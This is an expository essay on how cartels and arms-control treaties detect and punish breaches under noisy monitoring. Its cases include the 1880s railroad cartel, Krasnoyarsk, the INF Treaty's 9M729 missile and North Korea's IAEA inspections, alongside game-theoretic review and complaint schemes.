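Green and Porter thought that the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. A cartel called the Joint Executive Committee set the rate for carrying grain from Chicago to the East Coast, at a time when cartels were still legal. Its members included the New York Central, the Pennsylvania and the Baltimore and Ohio railways. Glenn Ellison, an economist who later re-examined the case, said in a 2022 lecture at MIT that the cartel's manager, Albert Fink, announced the official rate each week and hired people to count the railway cars leaving Chicago. Fink therefore knew how much grain each railway carried, but not whether it had secretly offered its customers a discount. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, the firms see the price but not the quantities.

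Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weeks of data from 1880 to 1886 on total grain shipments, the official rate and whether the Great Lakes were open to ships, which carried grain more cheaply. He estimated demand and supply together, letting the supply equation switch between a cooperative and a price-war level. He classified each week as cooperative or price-war, once from a trade newspaper's reports and once by using the statistical model to infer the cartel's state from prices and quantities.

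With the newspaper's classification, rates were about 46 per cent higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars. With the inferred classification they were about 72 per cent higher, averaging 28 cents per hundred pounds against 16. The share of variation the model explained also rose, from 32 to 86 per cent. About 28 per cent of the weeks fell in price wars. Porter rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and cost alone explained the figures. When the first war began, the rate dropped from 35 cents to 16 in a week, and it is hard to think of a cost that could have fallen so fast.

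Porter's result is good evidence that the railways alternated between two ways of setting prices, but it does not show what started the price wars. Green and Porter's theory requires that they follow suspicious signals. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison 1994) investigated the causes with a model that allowed unusual demand to persist from week to week and the chance of a price war to depend on what had happened the week before. On the estimates Ellison gave in the lecture, cooperation lasted about 38 weeks on average and a price war about 14. Porter had estimated that a 1 per cent rise in the rate lost only 0.8 per cent of the traffic, which left it unclear why the cartel had not charged more to earn more. Ellison's estimate was 1.8 per cent, which implies that the cooperative rates were already close to the monopoly level.

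Price wars became more likely after weeks in which one railway had an unusually large share of the traffic or total shipments were unusually high. Either could result from a secret discount. But the effects were barely significant and too small to deter cheating. Ellison roughly estimated that a railway could gain 10 per cent of the market by cheating while raising the chance of a price war by only a few per cent.

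Porter read the price wars as the normal working of a Green–Porter cartel, in which wars break out even if no one cheats. Ellison looked for weeks in which demand was suspiciously high at the official rate, and found suggestive signs that some railways had been giving secret discounts. Fink may have been so slow to start price wars that cheating was profitable, or he may have reacted to a sharper signal that Ellison's variables captured poorly. The data cannot settle the matter because they contain only eight to eleven price wars and record only the official rates. *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009) added data from the grain markets and linked the cartel's instability to unexpected shocks there, not to predictable swings in demand. This supports Green and Porter's account of why wars began, but it doesn't rule out cheating. The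 cartel is better evidence that an agreement can survive repeated penalties than that the penalties stopped members from breaking it.

### Monitoring that exposes too much

Fink's car counters revealed little that could hurt a railway, but military inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control, since a state willing to give the other side enough access can nearly always prove that it is complying.

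In their model, state B can secretly invest in arms and state A wants to prevent it. B decides whether to admit monitors. In each period an investment succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then sees that B is armed. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability q. Write M for what B would gain by becoming armed, k for the cost of one period's investment, and R for the most that A can offer B for complying, which comes out of the costs of war or arms racing that the deal saves. B loses R if the investment succeeds, or if it fails and A detects it. B therefore complies when

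δ(λ + q(1 − λ))R ≥ δλM − k.

For example, if δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, M = 6, k = 0.2 and R = 1.5, A needs a detection rate of at least 0.17. If B could arm twice as quickly (λ = 0.2), A would need at least 0.56. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum level of inspection, which they call the security requirement. The more A learns, the more it can expect to gain by attacking B or arming against it. A deal becomes impossible once what A could get by exploiting its access, plus what B could get by expelling the monitors and arming, exceeds the total value the two have to divide. If the minimum lies above the maximum, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

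Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the breach and however slow A's response. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of a breach at once and could respond at least as well as if there had been no deal. But they assume that a complying state never produces a bad signal, so their model leaves out the false alarms that cause all the losses in Green and Porter's cartel. In practice, wider access may also turn up more ambiguous findings, and the harm from those would count against a deal too.

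Their most detailed case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, and Washington took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Almost all the obstructed visits concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces or the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime, which is strong evidence that their fear was real. Coe and Vaynman's claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off is harder to accept, because it assumes that Washington would have settled for proof of disarmament.

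Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed limits on large warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the powers could rely on spies and newspapers instead. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, which Britain resisted, and no agreement followed. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover that some British stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". During the Cold War, talks on freezing strategic weapons failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved each side's view of the other.

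Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races and is little evidence of how much of that arming the trade-off caused. States may also be unwilling to bargain at all. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle.

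Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off by designing inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were too small and mobile for satellites to track reliably. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials concluded that they could not accept such inspections at home either. In the second round of talks the United States asked for access to only one production plant. It also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. The result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

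Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor that would report only whether a state was complying. This would protect the state's secrets only if the other side could not recruit the monitor's staff. By their account, the CIA penetrated the international inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

### Outputs or inputs, and when and where to look

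Monitors can watch a restricted output or the inputs used to make it. Findings about outputs are easier to interpret because the outputs are what the agreement is about. Watching them works well when they are large and slow to build, like battleships. Watching inputs gives earlier warning and can require less access. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the fissile material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into weapons. The plants that produce the material are few, large and slow. Turning it into weapons is a small, quick step that a state could carry out at many military bases, and it looks much like ordinary explosives testing.

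Monitoring inputs raises the false alarm rate because most inputs have innocent uses. In the 1920s the United States ruled out limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify the line between civilian production and military use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want to give up valuable civilian uses of a technology to limit its military ones. An AI agreement would face a similar choice between counting chips and examining the models that developers train on them.

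Continuous monitoring suits a place that every restricted item must pass through, such as the gate of a missile plant, where a sensor can check each item as it leaves. It leaves no gap between inspections in which to cheat, but it also keeps the monitor permanently close to whatever else the site contains.

Random visits require fewer inspectors and less exposure. Suppose a team can visit five of twenty sites each month. If it visits them in a known order, a cheat has almost four months between visits to work and clean up. If it picks the sites at random each month, the cheat's site has a one in four chance of a visit that month, and a six-month breach has an 82 per cent chance of coinciding with at least one visit. Random visits are less likely to catch a breach that takes only a few weeks, and they are of little use if the host can delay the inspectors at the gate.

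States most readily accept inspections that cover only declared sites, because they know in advance what the inspectors will see and can move unrelated secrets elsewhere. But a state that cheats can move the breach elsewhere too. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of breaches at declared sites and foreign intelligence would catch 10 per cent of those anywhere else, the detection rate that matters for deterrence is probably nearer 10 per cent. Inspecting declared sites still helps, because it forces the cheat to build a second, secret plant, which takes money and time and so reduces g.

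Access to undeclared sites closes this gap, but it also creates the sharpest conflict between transparency and security, because the most plausible hiding places are often places a government has other reasons to protect. How much of this access an agreement needs depends on how large a hidden breach must be to matter. The INF negotiators accepted less than full access, knowing that the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

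## Making a complaint

The deterrence test assumed that both parties see every bad signal. Under private monitoring, a party that did not see a bad signal can mistake the penalty for the first breach. By making a complaint before it starts the penalty, the party that saw the signal can tell the other about it.

### One misreading

Suppose A and B have the same payoffs as before. Each gets 2 if both comply and 0 if both breach. If only one breaches, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each party copies whatever it believes the other did in the previous period. In period 1 both comply, but A misreads B's compliance as a breach.

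| Period | A | B | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complies | complies | A misreads B |
| 2 | breaches | complies | A retaliates for period 1 |
| 3 | complies | breaches | B retaliates for period 2 |
| 4 | breaches | complies | A retaliates for period 3 |
| 5 | complies | breaches | B retaliates for period 4 |

From period 2 on, each party alternates between getting 3 and −1, an average of 1, and each believes that the other started it. A second misreading breaks the pattern but may leave both breaching. If each party misreads the other one time in twenty, whether the other complied or breached, over the long run they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four combinations of compliance and breach, and the average stays at 1. Making misreadings rarer doesn't raise this long-run average, because the misreadings that restore compliance become rarer too.

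If A had told B what it thought it saw, B could have explained itself. Even if B could not prove its innocence, both would have known that A's breach in period 2 was a penalty that would end in period 3.

A may prefer to say and do nothing. If A breaches in period 2, it gains 1 at once but raises the chance that B retaliates from 5 to 95 per cent. Retaliation would lower A's payoff by 3. Multiplying this by the 0.9 increase in probability and the discount factor, δ = 0.9, gives an expected loss of 2.43. A therefore does better by doing nothing, and if B expects this, B can cheat freely.

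### Reports that do not pay the reporter

Economists studied this problem in cartels whose members give secret discounts. A firm whose sales fall may suspect a rival of undercutting it, while firms with normal sales suspect nothing. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Kandori and Matsushima (1998) proved folk theorems for cases where firms voluntarily tell each other what they observed. Compte (1998) reached a similar result in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*. The signals stay private, but everyone hears the reports, and penalties depend only on the reports, so everyone knows when a penalty has begun.

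A party can lie in its reports. If B receives whatever A forfeits when B reports a breach, B has a reason to report one every period. If the penalty hurts both parties, B has a reason never to report a breach, and Compte notes that this makes sanctions hard to enforce.

Both 1998 papers deal with this by making sure that a party's report does not affect its own payoff. Any transfer between two parties depends only on what the others report (Obara, 2005, *Folk Theorem with Communication*). Suppose that a third party, C, reports the signals in the earlier example, where A forfeits benefits worth 3.33 to B after each bad signal, with p = 0.2 and q = 0.5. C gets the same whatever it reports, so it neither gains nor loses by being honest. A small favour from B could therefore persuade C to make a false report, and one from A could persuade it to stay silent. A state that is an ally or rival of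 A or B would be poorly suited to C's role.

Compte also found that the parties can reduce the losses from false alarms by delaying their reports. With the same error rates and g = 1, an honest party expects to lose 0.67 per period if penalties are decided every period. Suppose instead that the observers publish three periods of readings together and penalise A only if all three are bad. An honest A faces a 0.8 per cent chance of this, and one breach raises the chance to 2 per cent. Ignoring discounting within the three periods, a penalty of 83 is enough to deter the breach (0.012 × 83 ≈ 1). An honest A then expects to lose 0.67 every three periods, or 0.22 per period.

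The observers must keep the readings secret until the end. If A learned that its first reading was good, it would know that no penalty could follow and would cheat in the next two periods. The parties must also value the future enough to make a penalty of 83 possible. At δ = 0.9 it is impossible, because the whole agreement is worth only 20 to each of them. A real breach also continues undisturbed while the observers wait.

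### Two parties and no witness

The device needs at least three parties, but many arms control treaties have only two. Compte could not prove the same theorem for two parties, though he showed that they can almost always get close to an efficient outcome. Obara's theorem covers two parties. It relies on comparing their reports, so that a lie looks odd next to what the other party says.

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, base an entire agreement on such comparisons. Suppose two states promise to survey a shared fish stock carefully each year, and each can secretly save money by doing a poor survey. The results agree nine times in ten if both surveys are careful, but only six times in ten if one state does a poor survey, whatever that state reports. If disagreement is the bad signal, then p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, a ratio of 4, well above the 1.5 that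 the usual payoffs require. A state that surveyed carefully and then lied about the result would make disagreement far more likely, so it has no reason to lie.

This works because a cheater does not know what the other side will report. It would help less against a government that builds banned missiles and knows roughly what its rival's satellites can detect. Awaya and Krishna also give an example in which communication does not help, because the parties' signals become more closely correlated after a breach.

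Cartels have often preferred evidence that members could not easily forge. *Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication* (Mouraviev, 2006) describes how producers of choline chloride, a feed additive, met every six months to compare their sales and checked the figures through a European trade association. A firm that cannot falsify its report can hide its sales only by withholding the report, which the other members would notice. According to *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007), the citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' reports. Some cartels made firms that sold more than their quota compensate those that sold less, so any firm could have gained by understating its sales. The paper does not settle what would have kept the reports honest without an audit.

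### Cooperating without talking

In principle, patient parties can manage without complaints. In the two-party example, if each party retaliates after only about 41 per cent of the breaches it thinks it sees, the expected loss from committing a breach falls from 2.43 to 1, which equals the gain. Each party is then willing both to comply and to retaliate when the plan calls for it, and the long-run average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.93. But A would do equally well by retaliating always or never, so it has no particular reason to keep to 41 per cent, and B's compliance depends on that rate.

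*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2011) extends this idea to almost any pattern of private signals, provided each party can receive enough different signals. Eight are enough for two parties with two actions each. Sugaya (2022) later published a two-party version under the same title.

In Sugaya's complete proof, which runs to 53 sections, the parties divide time into long phases. At the start of each phase, a party can be generous or harsh to another. Both choices are equally good for it, so it is willing to become harsh after seeing a bad record. To coordinate within a phase, the parties send messages through their actions, which the others read through the same noisy signals.

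The result matters for firms that antitrust law forbids to talk to each other. It matters less for governments, which can send diplomats and so don't need to communicate by complying with a treaty and breaking it in an agreed pattern. Like the 1994 theorem, Sugaya's gives no figure for how patient the players must be. Awaya and Krishna hold patience fixed and find that, for some kinds of noisy signal, talking allows more cooperation than any plan without it.

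### The Sugar Institute

Records of real complaints inside a cartel are rare. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), Genesove and Mullin studied detailed notes of weekly meetings at the Sugar Institute, a trade association of American cane sugar refiners founded in the late 1920s. Its members owned nearly all of the industry's capacity. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, also by Genesove and Mullin, explains that the Institute never fixed prices or set quotas. Its code of ethics made price cuts easier to detect. For example, it discouraged refiners from using the same firm as both broker and warehouse, because a generous storage fee could hide a discount.

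Refiners still suspected one another of secret concessions, and they brought their accusations to the Institute. The accused refiner could answer before the others retaliated, and the members tried to establish whether it had cheated. Refiners also used the meetings to explain moves that could be mistaken for cheating. Mouraviev reads the study as showing that communication strengthened the cartel by helping it detect cheating and avoid mistaken findings.

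Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, the sugar refiners did cheat, and the others tended to match the offending concession instead of starting a general price war. Genesove and Mullin attribute this limited retaliation partly to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents.

A small gain from cheating may also explain it. If a discount to a few customers is worth only 0.1 per period, with c = 2, p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the deterrence test requires a penalty equal to about a ninth of one lost period of cooperation. A general price war would have been a far larger penalty than needed. But the notes cover only the suspicions that members raised, so we cannot tell from them how many discounts went unnoticed. The Institute also had less power to audit its members than a company has to audit its divisions. The Supreme Court ruled against the Institute in 1936.

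### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles. It also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where delegates from the two governments met in private at least twice a year to discuss compliance. The commission could decide a dispute only if both sides agreed.

It settled several early complaints. In 1973 the United States asked why the Soviet Union was digging more missile silos. The Soviets replied that the silos were for launch-control equipment, and American analysts later accepted this. The Soviet Union complained that the United States had put shelters over its silos, which made them harder to see from space, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. In each case the accused country had either an innocent explanation or an easy remedy.

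In mid-1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help direct a nationwide missile defence. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The United States asked for a special session of the commission, but the Soviet Union refused. The Americans then raised the issue at the regular session that autumn. The Soviet delegates said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. American officials replied that it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and was poorly aimed for tracking satellites.

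In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation. A year later it called the radar a violation without qualification. The Soviet Union maintained its explanation and complained in turn about American early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 it let American congressmen visit the unfinished site, and the following month it suspended construction. At a review of the treaty in August 1988, the United States said it would not sign a new agreement on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation.

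The Soviet Union first offered to dismantle the radar in exchange for American concessions on missile defence. In September 1989 it dropped that condition, and on 23 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth about the site, though a new government had an obvious interest in blaming the old one. Soviet participants later explained that building in the far north, where the treaty would have allowed such a radar, would have cost much more.

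### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Either side could bring a complaint by calling the treaty's Special Verification Commission into session.

In 2013 the United States told Russia it was concerned about a Russian cruise missile. In July 2014 it publicly announced that Russia had violated the INF Treaty by testing a missile with a banned range, but it did not name the missile or describe the tests. Russia denied any violation and said the Americans had not given enough detail to identify the missile. The United States said it had given enough. Russia had its own complaints, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles.

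The commission met in November 2016 and again in December 2017. By early 2017 American officials were reporting that Russia had deployed the missile. A US official publicly identified it as the 9M729 in late November 2017. Russia then acknowledged that a missile of that name existed but said its range was below 500 kilometres.

The treaty's rules had made the breach easier to hide. They allowed a party to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, even at a banned range. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each kind of test looked permissible by itself.

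On 4 December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding the same day. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military officers what it said were the missile's launcher and canister, and gave the range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, saying a stationary display could not prove how far the missile could fly. The United States suspended its obligations in February, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

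### What consultation achieved

Neither commission settled its dispute, but the complaints were of some use. They committed the accused government to a specific claim, that the radar tracked satellites or that the missile flew less than 500 kilometres, which other governments could then judge. Once the United States publicly named the 9M729, Russia stopped professing uncertainty about which missile was at issue. The American case eventually persuaded the NATO allies, some of whom might otherwise have blamed Washington alone for the treaty's end.

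The complaint procedures do little to explain why the Soviet Union gave up its radar but Russia kept its missile. The radar had no military value until it was finished, and nobody could hide it, so Washington could wait six years. The 9M729 was useful as soon as Russia deployed it, and photographs could not show its range. The gains from cooperation also differed. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted further arms agreements, and the radar was an obstacle to them. By 2018 both Washington and Moscow had complained that the INF Treaty bound them while China freely built the same kinds of missiles.

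### When complaints fail

A false accusation may be an honest mistake. In January 1984, a Reagan administration report accused the Soviet Union of violating arms control agreements by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk and by testing nuclear weapons above the permitted yield. The accusation about the radar was right, but the one about the tests relied on a formula that exaggerated the yields. Moscow could use the weaker accusation to cast doubt on the stronger one. A complaint procedure can reduce this risk by requiring the accuser to state the observation, its likely error and what evidence would settle the matter.

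Deliberate false accusations need a different remedy. If nobody can keep the accuser's payoff separate from its report, the agreement can penalize the accuser when its complaint is rejected. Suppose again that a successful complaint moves 3.33 from A to B, and that reviewers uphold half of all true complaints and one in five false ones. An invented complaint then earns B 0.67 on average. If B loses 0.83 for each rejected complaint, it gains nothing on average by inventing one, while a true complaint still earns it 1.25. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a mild version of this penalty, as a state that abuses its right to demand an inspection may have to pay for the inspection. But a penalty also discourages honest parties with weak evidence, which is often all that is available for an early warning.

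Governments may also keep quiet, or complain too vaguely, because a full account would reveal how they detected the violation. Washington did not publicly identify the 9M729 missile until four years after raising it with Moscow. Mouraviev's cartels face a similar risk, because their meetings leave evidence for prosecutors. In his model, communication can be most profitable only when firms are moderately patient, because very patient firms can deter cheating without it and impatient ones would cheat openly.

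The best protection against this kind of silence is to monitor the agreement using instruments that both sides know about, so that a party can show the readings without revealing a secret. When the evidence comes from spies, the accuser can name a place or an object and ask the other side to show that it is innocent. The accuser could also share the evidence in confidence with an independent fact-finder.

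An accused party that expects to lose may stall. The talks about Krasnoyarsk lasted six years and those about the 9M729 more than five, and neither commission could impose a deadline. Stalling weakens deterrence in the same way as slow discovery, by delaying the penalty. With c = 2, g = 1 and δ = 0.9, even a permanent penalty for a breach known with certainty fails to deter if it starts more than ten periods after the breach began.

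An agreement can set a deadline for the accused to answer and send the case to the next stage if the accused misses it. It can also require the accused to suspend the disputed activity during the talks, as the Soviet Union eventually did at Krasnoyarsk, so that it gains nothing more by delaying. But B could then halt a lawful programme of A's just by complaining, so the suspension should be short unless early evidence supports the complaint.

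Treating a refusal to answer as proof of guilt would speed up the process further, but a government that is complying may have other secrets to protect, as Iraq did. It is better to treat a refusal as one more bad signal, with its own false alarm rate.

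## Reviewing the evidence

After a party complains, someone must decide whether the evidence justifies a penalty. The decision is more reliable if it rests on many observations, because an honest party will often have one bad reading but seldom a long run of them. A review pools observations before anyone is penalized. This takes time, and the penalty usually has to be harsher in the rare cases where the record is bad enough to justify one.

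### Judging a record instead of a reading

Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, studied an employer who cannot see how hard an agent works, only whether each period's work succeeds. The two follow what he called a review strategy:

1. For R periods the employer pays the full agreed wage, whatever the results.
2. The employer then counts the successes. The agent passes if the count reaches a quota, which is the number that honest effort would produce on average, less a margin B.
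3. If the agent passes, a new review begins with a clean record.
4. If the agent fails, both revert for M periods to the low pay and low effort of a one-off deal. Then a new review begins.

The employer must also keep paying until the review is over. If it stops early, the agent cuts its effort for the rest of the block and for a stated number of periods afterwards.

Two treaty parties could count bad signals in the same way. Suppose again that the false alarm rate p is 0.2 and the detection rate q is 0.5. An honest party then averages four bad signals in a block of twenty periods. If a party is penalised only for eight or more, an honest party fails 3 per cent of reviews, while a party that breaches in every period fails 87 per cent. If each review used only one signal, these failure rates would be 20 and 50 per cent.

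Longer blocks separate honest agents from shirkers even better. Chance variation in the count grows roughly with the square root of the block's length. Radner lets the margin grow faster than that but more slowly than the block. As blocks get longer, honest agents almost never fail, and the share of periods in which an agent can shirk within the margin shrinks towards zero. He proves that sufficiently patient players can get as close to the efficient outcome as they like.

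The margin still leaves room for modest cheating. A party that breaches in five of the twenty periods raises its risk of failing only from 3 to about 15 per cent. Radner also points out that an agent who can see its record will adjust its behaviour to it. A party with no bad signals after thirteen periods can breach in the remaining seven without risk of failing, because it cannot reach eight. A party that already has eight has failed, so further breaches do not add to its penalty. Radner suggested rewarding agents who beat the quota and making the penalty longer for larger shortfalls, but did not know whether these changes would achieve the best possible result.

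Pooling also doesn't correct an error that is the same in every period. Radner's analysis assumes that chance events are independent from one period to the next. The American formula overestimated Soviet nuclear yields every time, so an honest tester near the cap would have failed a review of any length.

Reviews may have only a small advantage when signals show who cheated. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that, under such a condition, the losses from review strategies and from plans that respond to each public signal shrink with the same power of 1 − δ as players become more patient. Reviews probably help more when everyone must share the penalty, because patience alone does not reduce the losses from false alarms in that case.

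### Holding back the readings

Parties cannot adjust their behaviour to signals they have not yet seen. In 1991, Pearce and colleagues analysed a scheme in which the players learn the signals only every n periods and a penalty follows only if all n are bad. The earlier example, in which observers publish three readings together, is the case where n is 3.

Let L be the size of the penalty. A party that complies throughout faces it with probability pⁿ. If the party breaches once, one of the n readings is bad with probability q instead of p, so the probability becomes qpⁿ⁻¹. The increase is (q − p)pⁿ⁻¹. Ignoring discounting within the block, the penalty deters a single breach if

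L ≥ g/((q − p)pⁿ⁻¹).

At the smallest such L, an honest party expects to lose pⁿL = gp/(q − p) per block. This is the same price of noise as before, but the party now pays it once every n periods, so the loss per period is

gp/(n(q − p)).

The table uses p = 0.2, q = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 2. Its last column assumes that both parties bear the penalty, so the most they can threaten is the loss of all future cooperation.

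| n | Penalty needed | Chance of it if honest | Chance after one breach | Loss per period | Smallest δ, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 20% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 4% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 83.3 | 0.8% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.98 |

Each extra period multiplies the necessary penalty by five, or 1/p, while the savings get smaller. A party also loses by breaching more than once in a block, because each additional breach makes the penalty 2.5 times as likely. Two breaches gain 2 but lose 3.5 on average, and three gain 3 but lose 9.75.

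Releasing the readings early destroys this balance. As in the earlier example, a party that learns its first reading was good can breach freely until the block ends. If it learns instead that the first two of three readings were bad, a breach in the third period raises its expected loss by 25 (0.3 × 83.3), far more than deterrence requires. A party that sees neither reading has a 4 per cent chance of being in that position, so a breach raises its expected loss by 1 (4 per cent of 25), exactly what it would gain by breaching.

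Governments would find such secrecy hard to arrange. A state that conducts a nuclear test can measure the yield itself, and a host learns from a request for a second visit that the first one raised doubts. Secrecy would also prevent an accused party from seeing a reading and explaining it.

Waiting is dangerous if a continuing breach makes the cheat stronger over time. The formulas assume that each breach earns only g. A state that accumulates plutonium may have enough for a weapon before the block ends, and a penalty that would have deterred it at the start may then be hard to impose. Under an AI agreement, a long review could use up the time available for a response.

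Using more instruments can partly substitute for observing over a longer time. Suppose three instruments with independent errors observe the same period, each with p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, and a penalty follows only if all three readings are bad. The combined false alarm rate is 0.8 per cent and the detection rate is 12.5 per cent. A penalty of 8.5 is enough, and honest parties lose only 0.07 per period. Three simultaneous readings work better than three successive ones because a single breach affects all of them.

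### A judge without force

The models so far assume that someone reports violations and that the others act on the reports, but doing either can leave people worse off. Medieval European merchants had this problem when a trader from a distant town sold poor goods at a fair and did not come back. Private judges heard disputes under commercial rules known as the law merchant, but they often could not enforce a ruling against a trader who had left.

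In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) explain how such a judge could still keep traders honest. In their model, two traders each earn 1 if both are honest and 0 if both cheat. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner takes a loss. No two traders meet twice and nobody knows a new partner's history, so without a judge everyone cheats.

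The judge changes this by keeping records. Before a deal, each trader can pay a fee Q to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment. After the deal, a trader who consulted the judge and was cheated can appeal at a cost C, and the judge awards damages J if the complaint is true. Nobody can force the cheat to pay. Paying the damages costs the cheat f(J), which is at least J because the transfer itself may be costly. If the cheat refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment, and later partners will not deal honestly with that trader.

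A trader who does not consult the judge loses the right to appeal, and the partner, who can see this, cheats. Traders therefore consult the judge to protect themselves, and by doing so learn whom to shun. The system works if the following incentives hold.

| Who | Must prefer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trader before a deal | consulting the judge to losing the deal | Q ≤ 1 |
| Trader with an honest partner | honesty to cheating and paying damages | f(J) ≥ α − 1 |
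| Victim | appealing to dropping the matter | J ≥ C |
| Trader who has lost a case | paying to losing all later trade | f(J) ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) |
| Trader whom the judge threatens | refusing a bribe to paying it | α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) |

The last condition concerns a corrupt judge who threatens to report a false debt unless an honest trader pays. In the model, traders refuse and do without the judge for that period, so the judge loses a fee. They refuse because anyone who pays once will face the same demand before every later deal, for an amount that takes all the profit.

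In one of the paper's numerical examples, cheating earns 7, the consultation fee is 1/3, an appeal costs 3, and half of any wealth is lost in transfer. The first four conditions then hold at a discount factor of 0.9, since paying damages costs the cheat 6 and future trade is worth exactly 6. The condition against extortion fails because it needs a discount factor of about 0.91. Milgrom and colleagues leave other kinds of corruption unsolved. They thought the hardest to prevent would be a cheat bribing the judge to conceal an unpaid judgment.

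The model has two weaknesses as a guide to treaties. First, it assumes that the judge always discovers the truth once somebody appeals, so it contains no false alarms. Second, its historical basis is disputed. The model was partly inspired by the fairs of Champagne, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century, but *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) finds that public authorities enforced contracts there. Even Milgrom and colleagues note that the fairs controlled entry and exit and could imprison a merchant caught cheating. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that a judge without force was enough, though the incentives in the model don't depend on them.

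### North Korea and the inspectors, 1992–1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has no force of its own either. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, but its inspection agreement with the agency took effect only in April 1992. North Korea declared its nuclear material the following month. The IAEA told the UN Security Council that the declaration included a small quantity of plutonium from a nearly completed plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

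North Korea said it had separated this plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inspectors' findings began to contradict this in July 1992. The plutonium did not match the history North Korea gave for the fuel, or the waste that had supposedly come from the same operation. One possible explanation was that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared.

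The agency took more samples, requested operating records and asked to see two places at the Nyongbyon research centre that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. During short visits in September, inspectors found that one was unrelated to nuclear work. The other appeared to be a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it had an underground level, which the inspectors had not seen. By January 1993 the agency also wanted to visit another suspected waste site at the centre.

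North Korea refused, saying that both sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts and that military sites were not exempt. It told North Korea in January that it could not rule out undeclared plutonium, whether "grams or kilograms".

On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, which the agreement allowed if the available information was inadequate. Talks in Vienna on 20 and 21 February made no progress. On 25 February the agency's board of governors called on North Korea to grant access without delay and asked Blix to report again within a month. On 10 March North Korea put off its answer, citing a military exercise by the United States and South Korea. Two days later it announced its withdrawal from the treaty, which required three months'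 notice.

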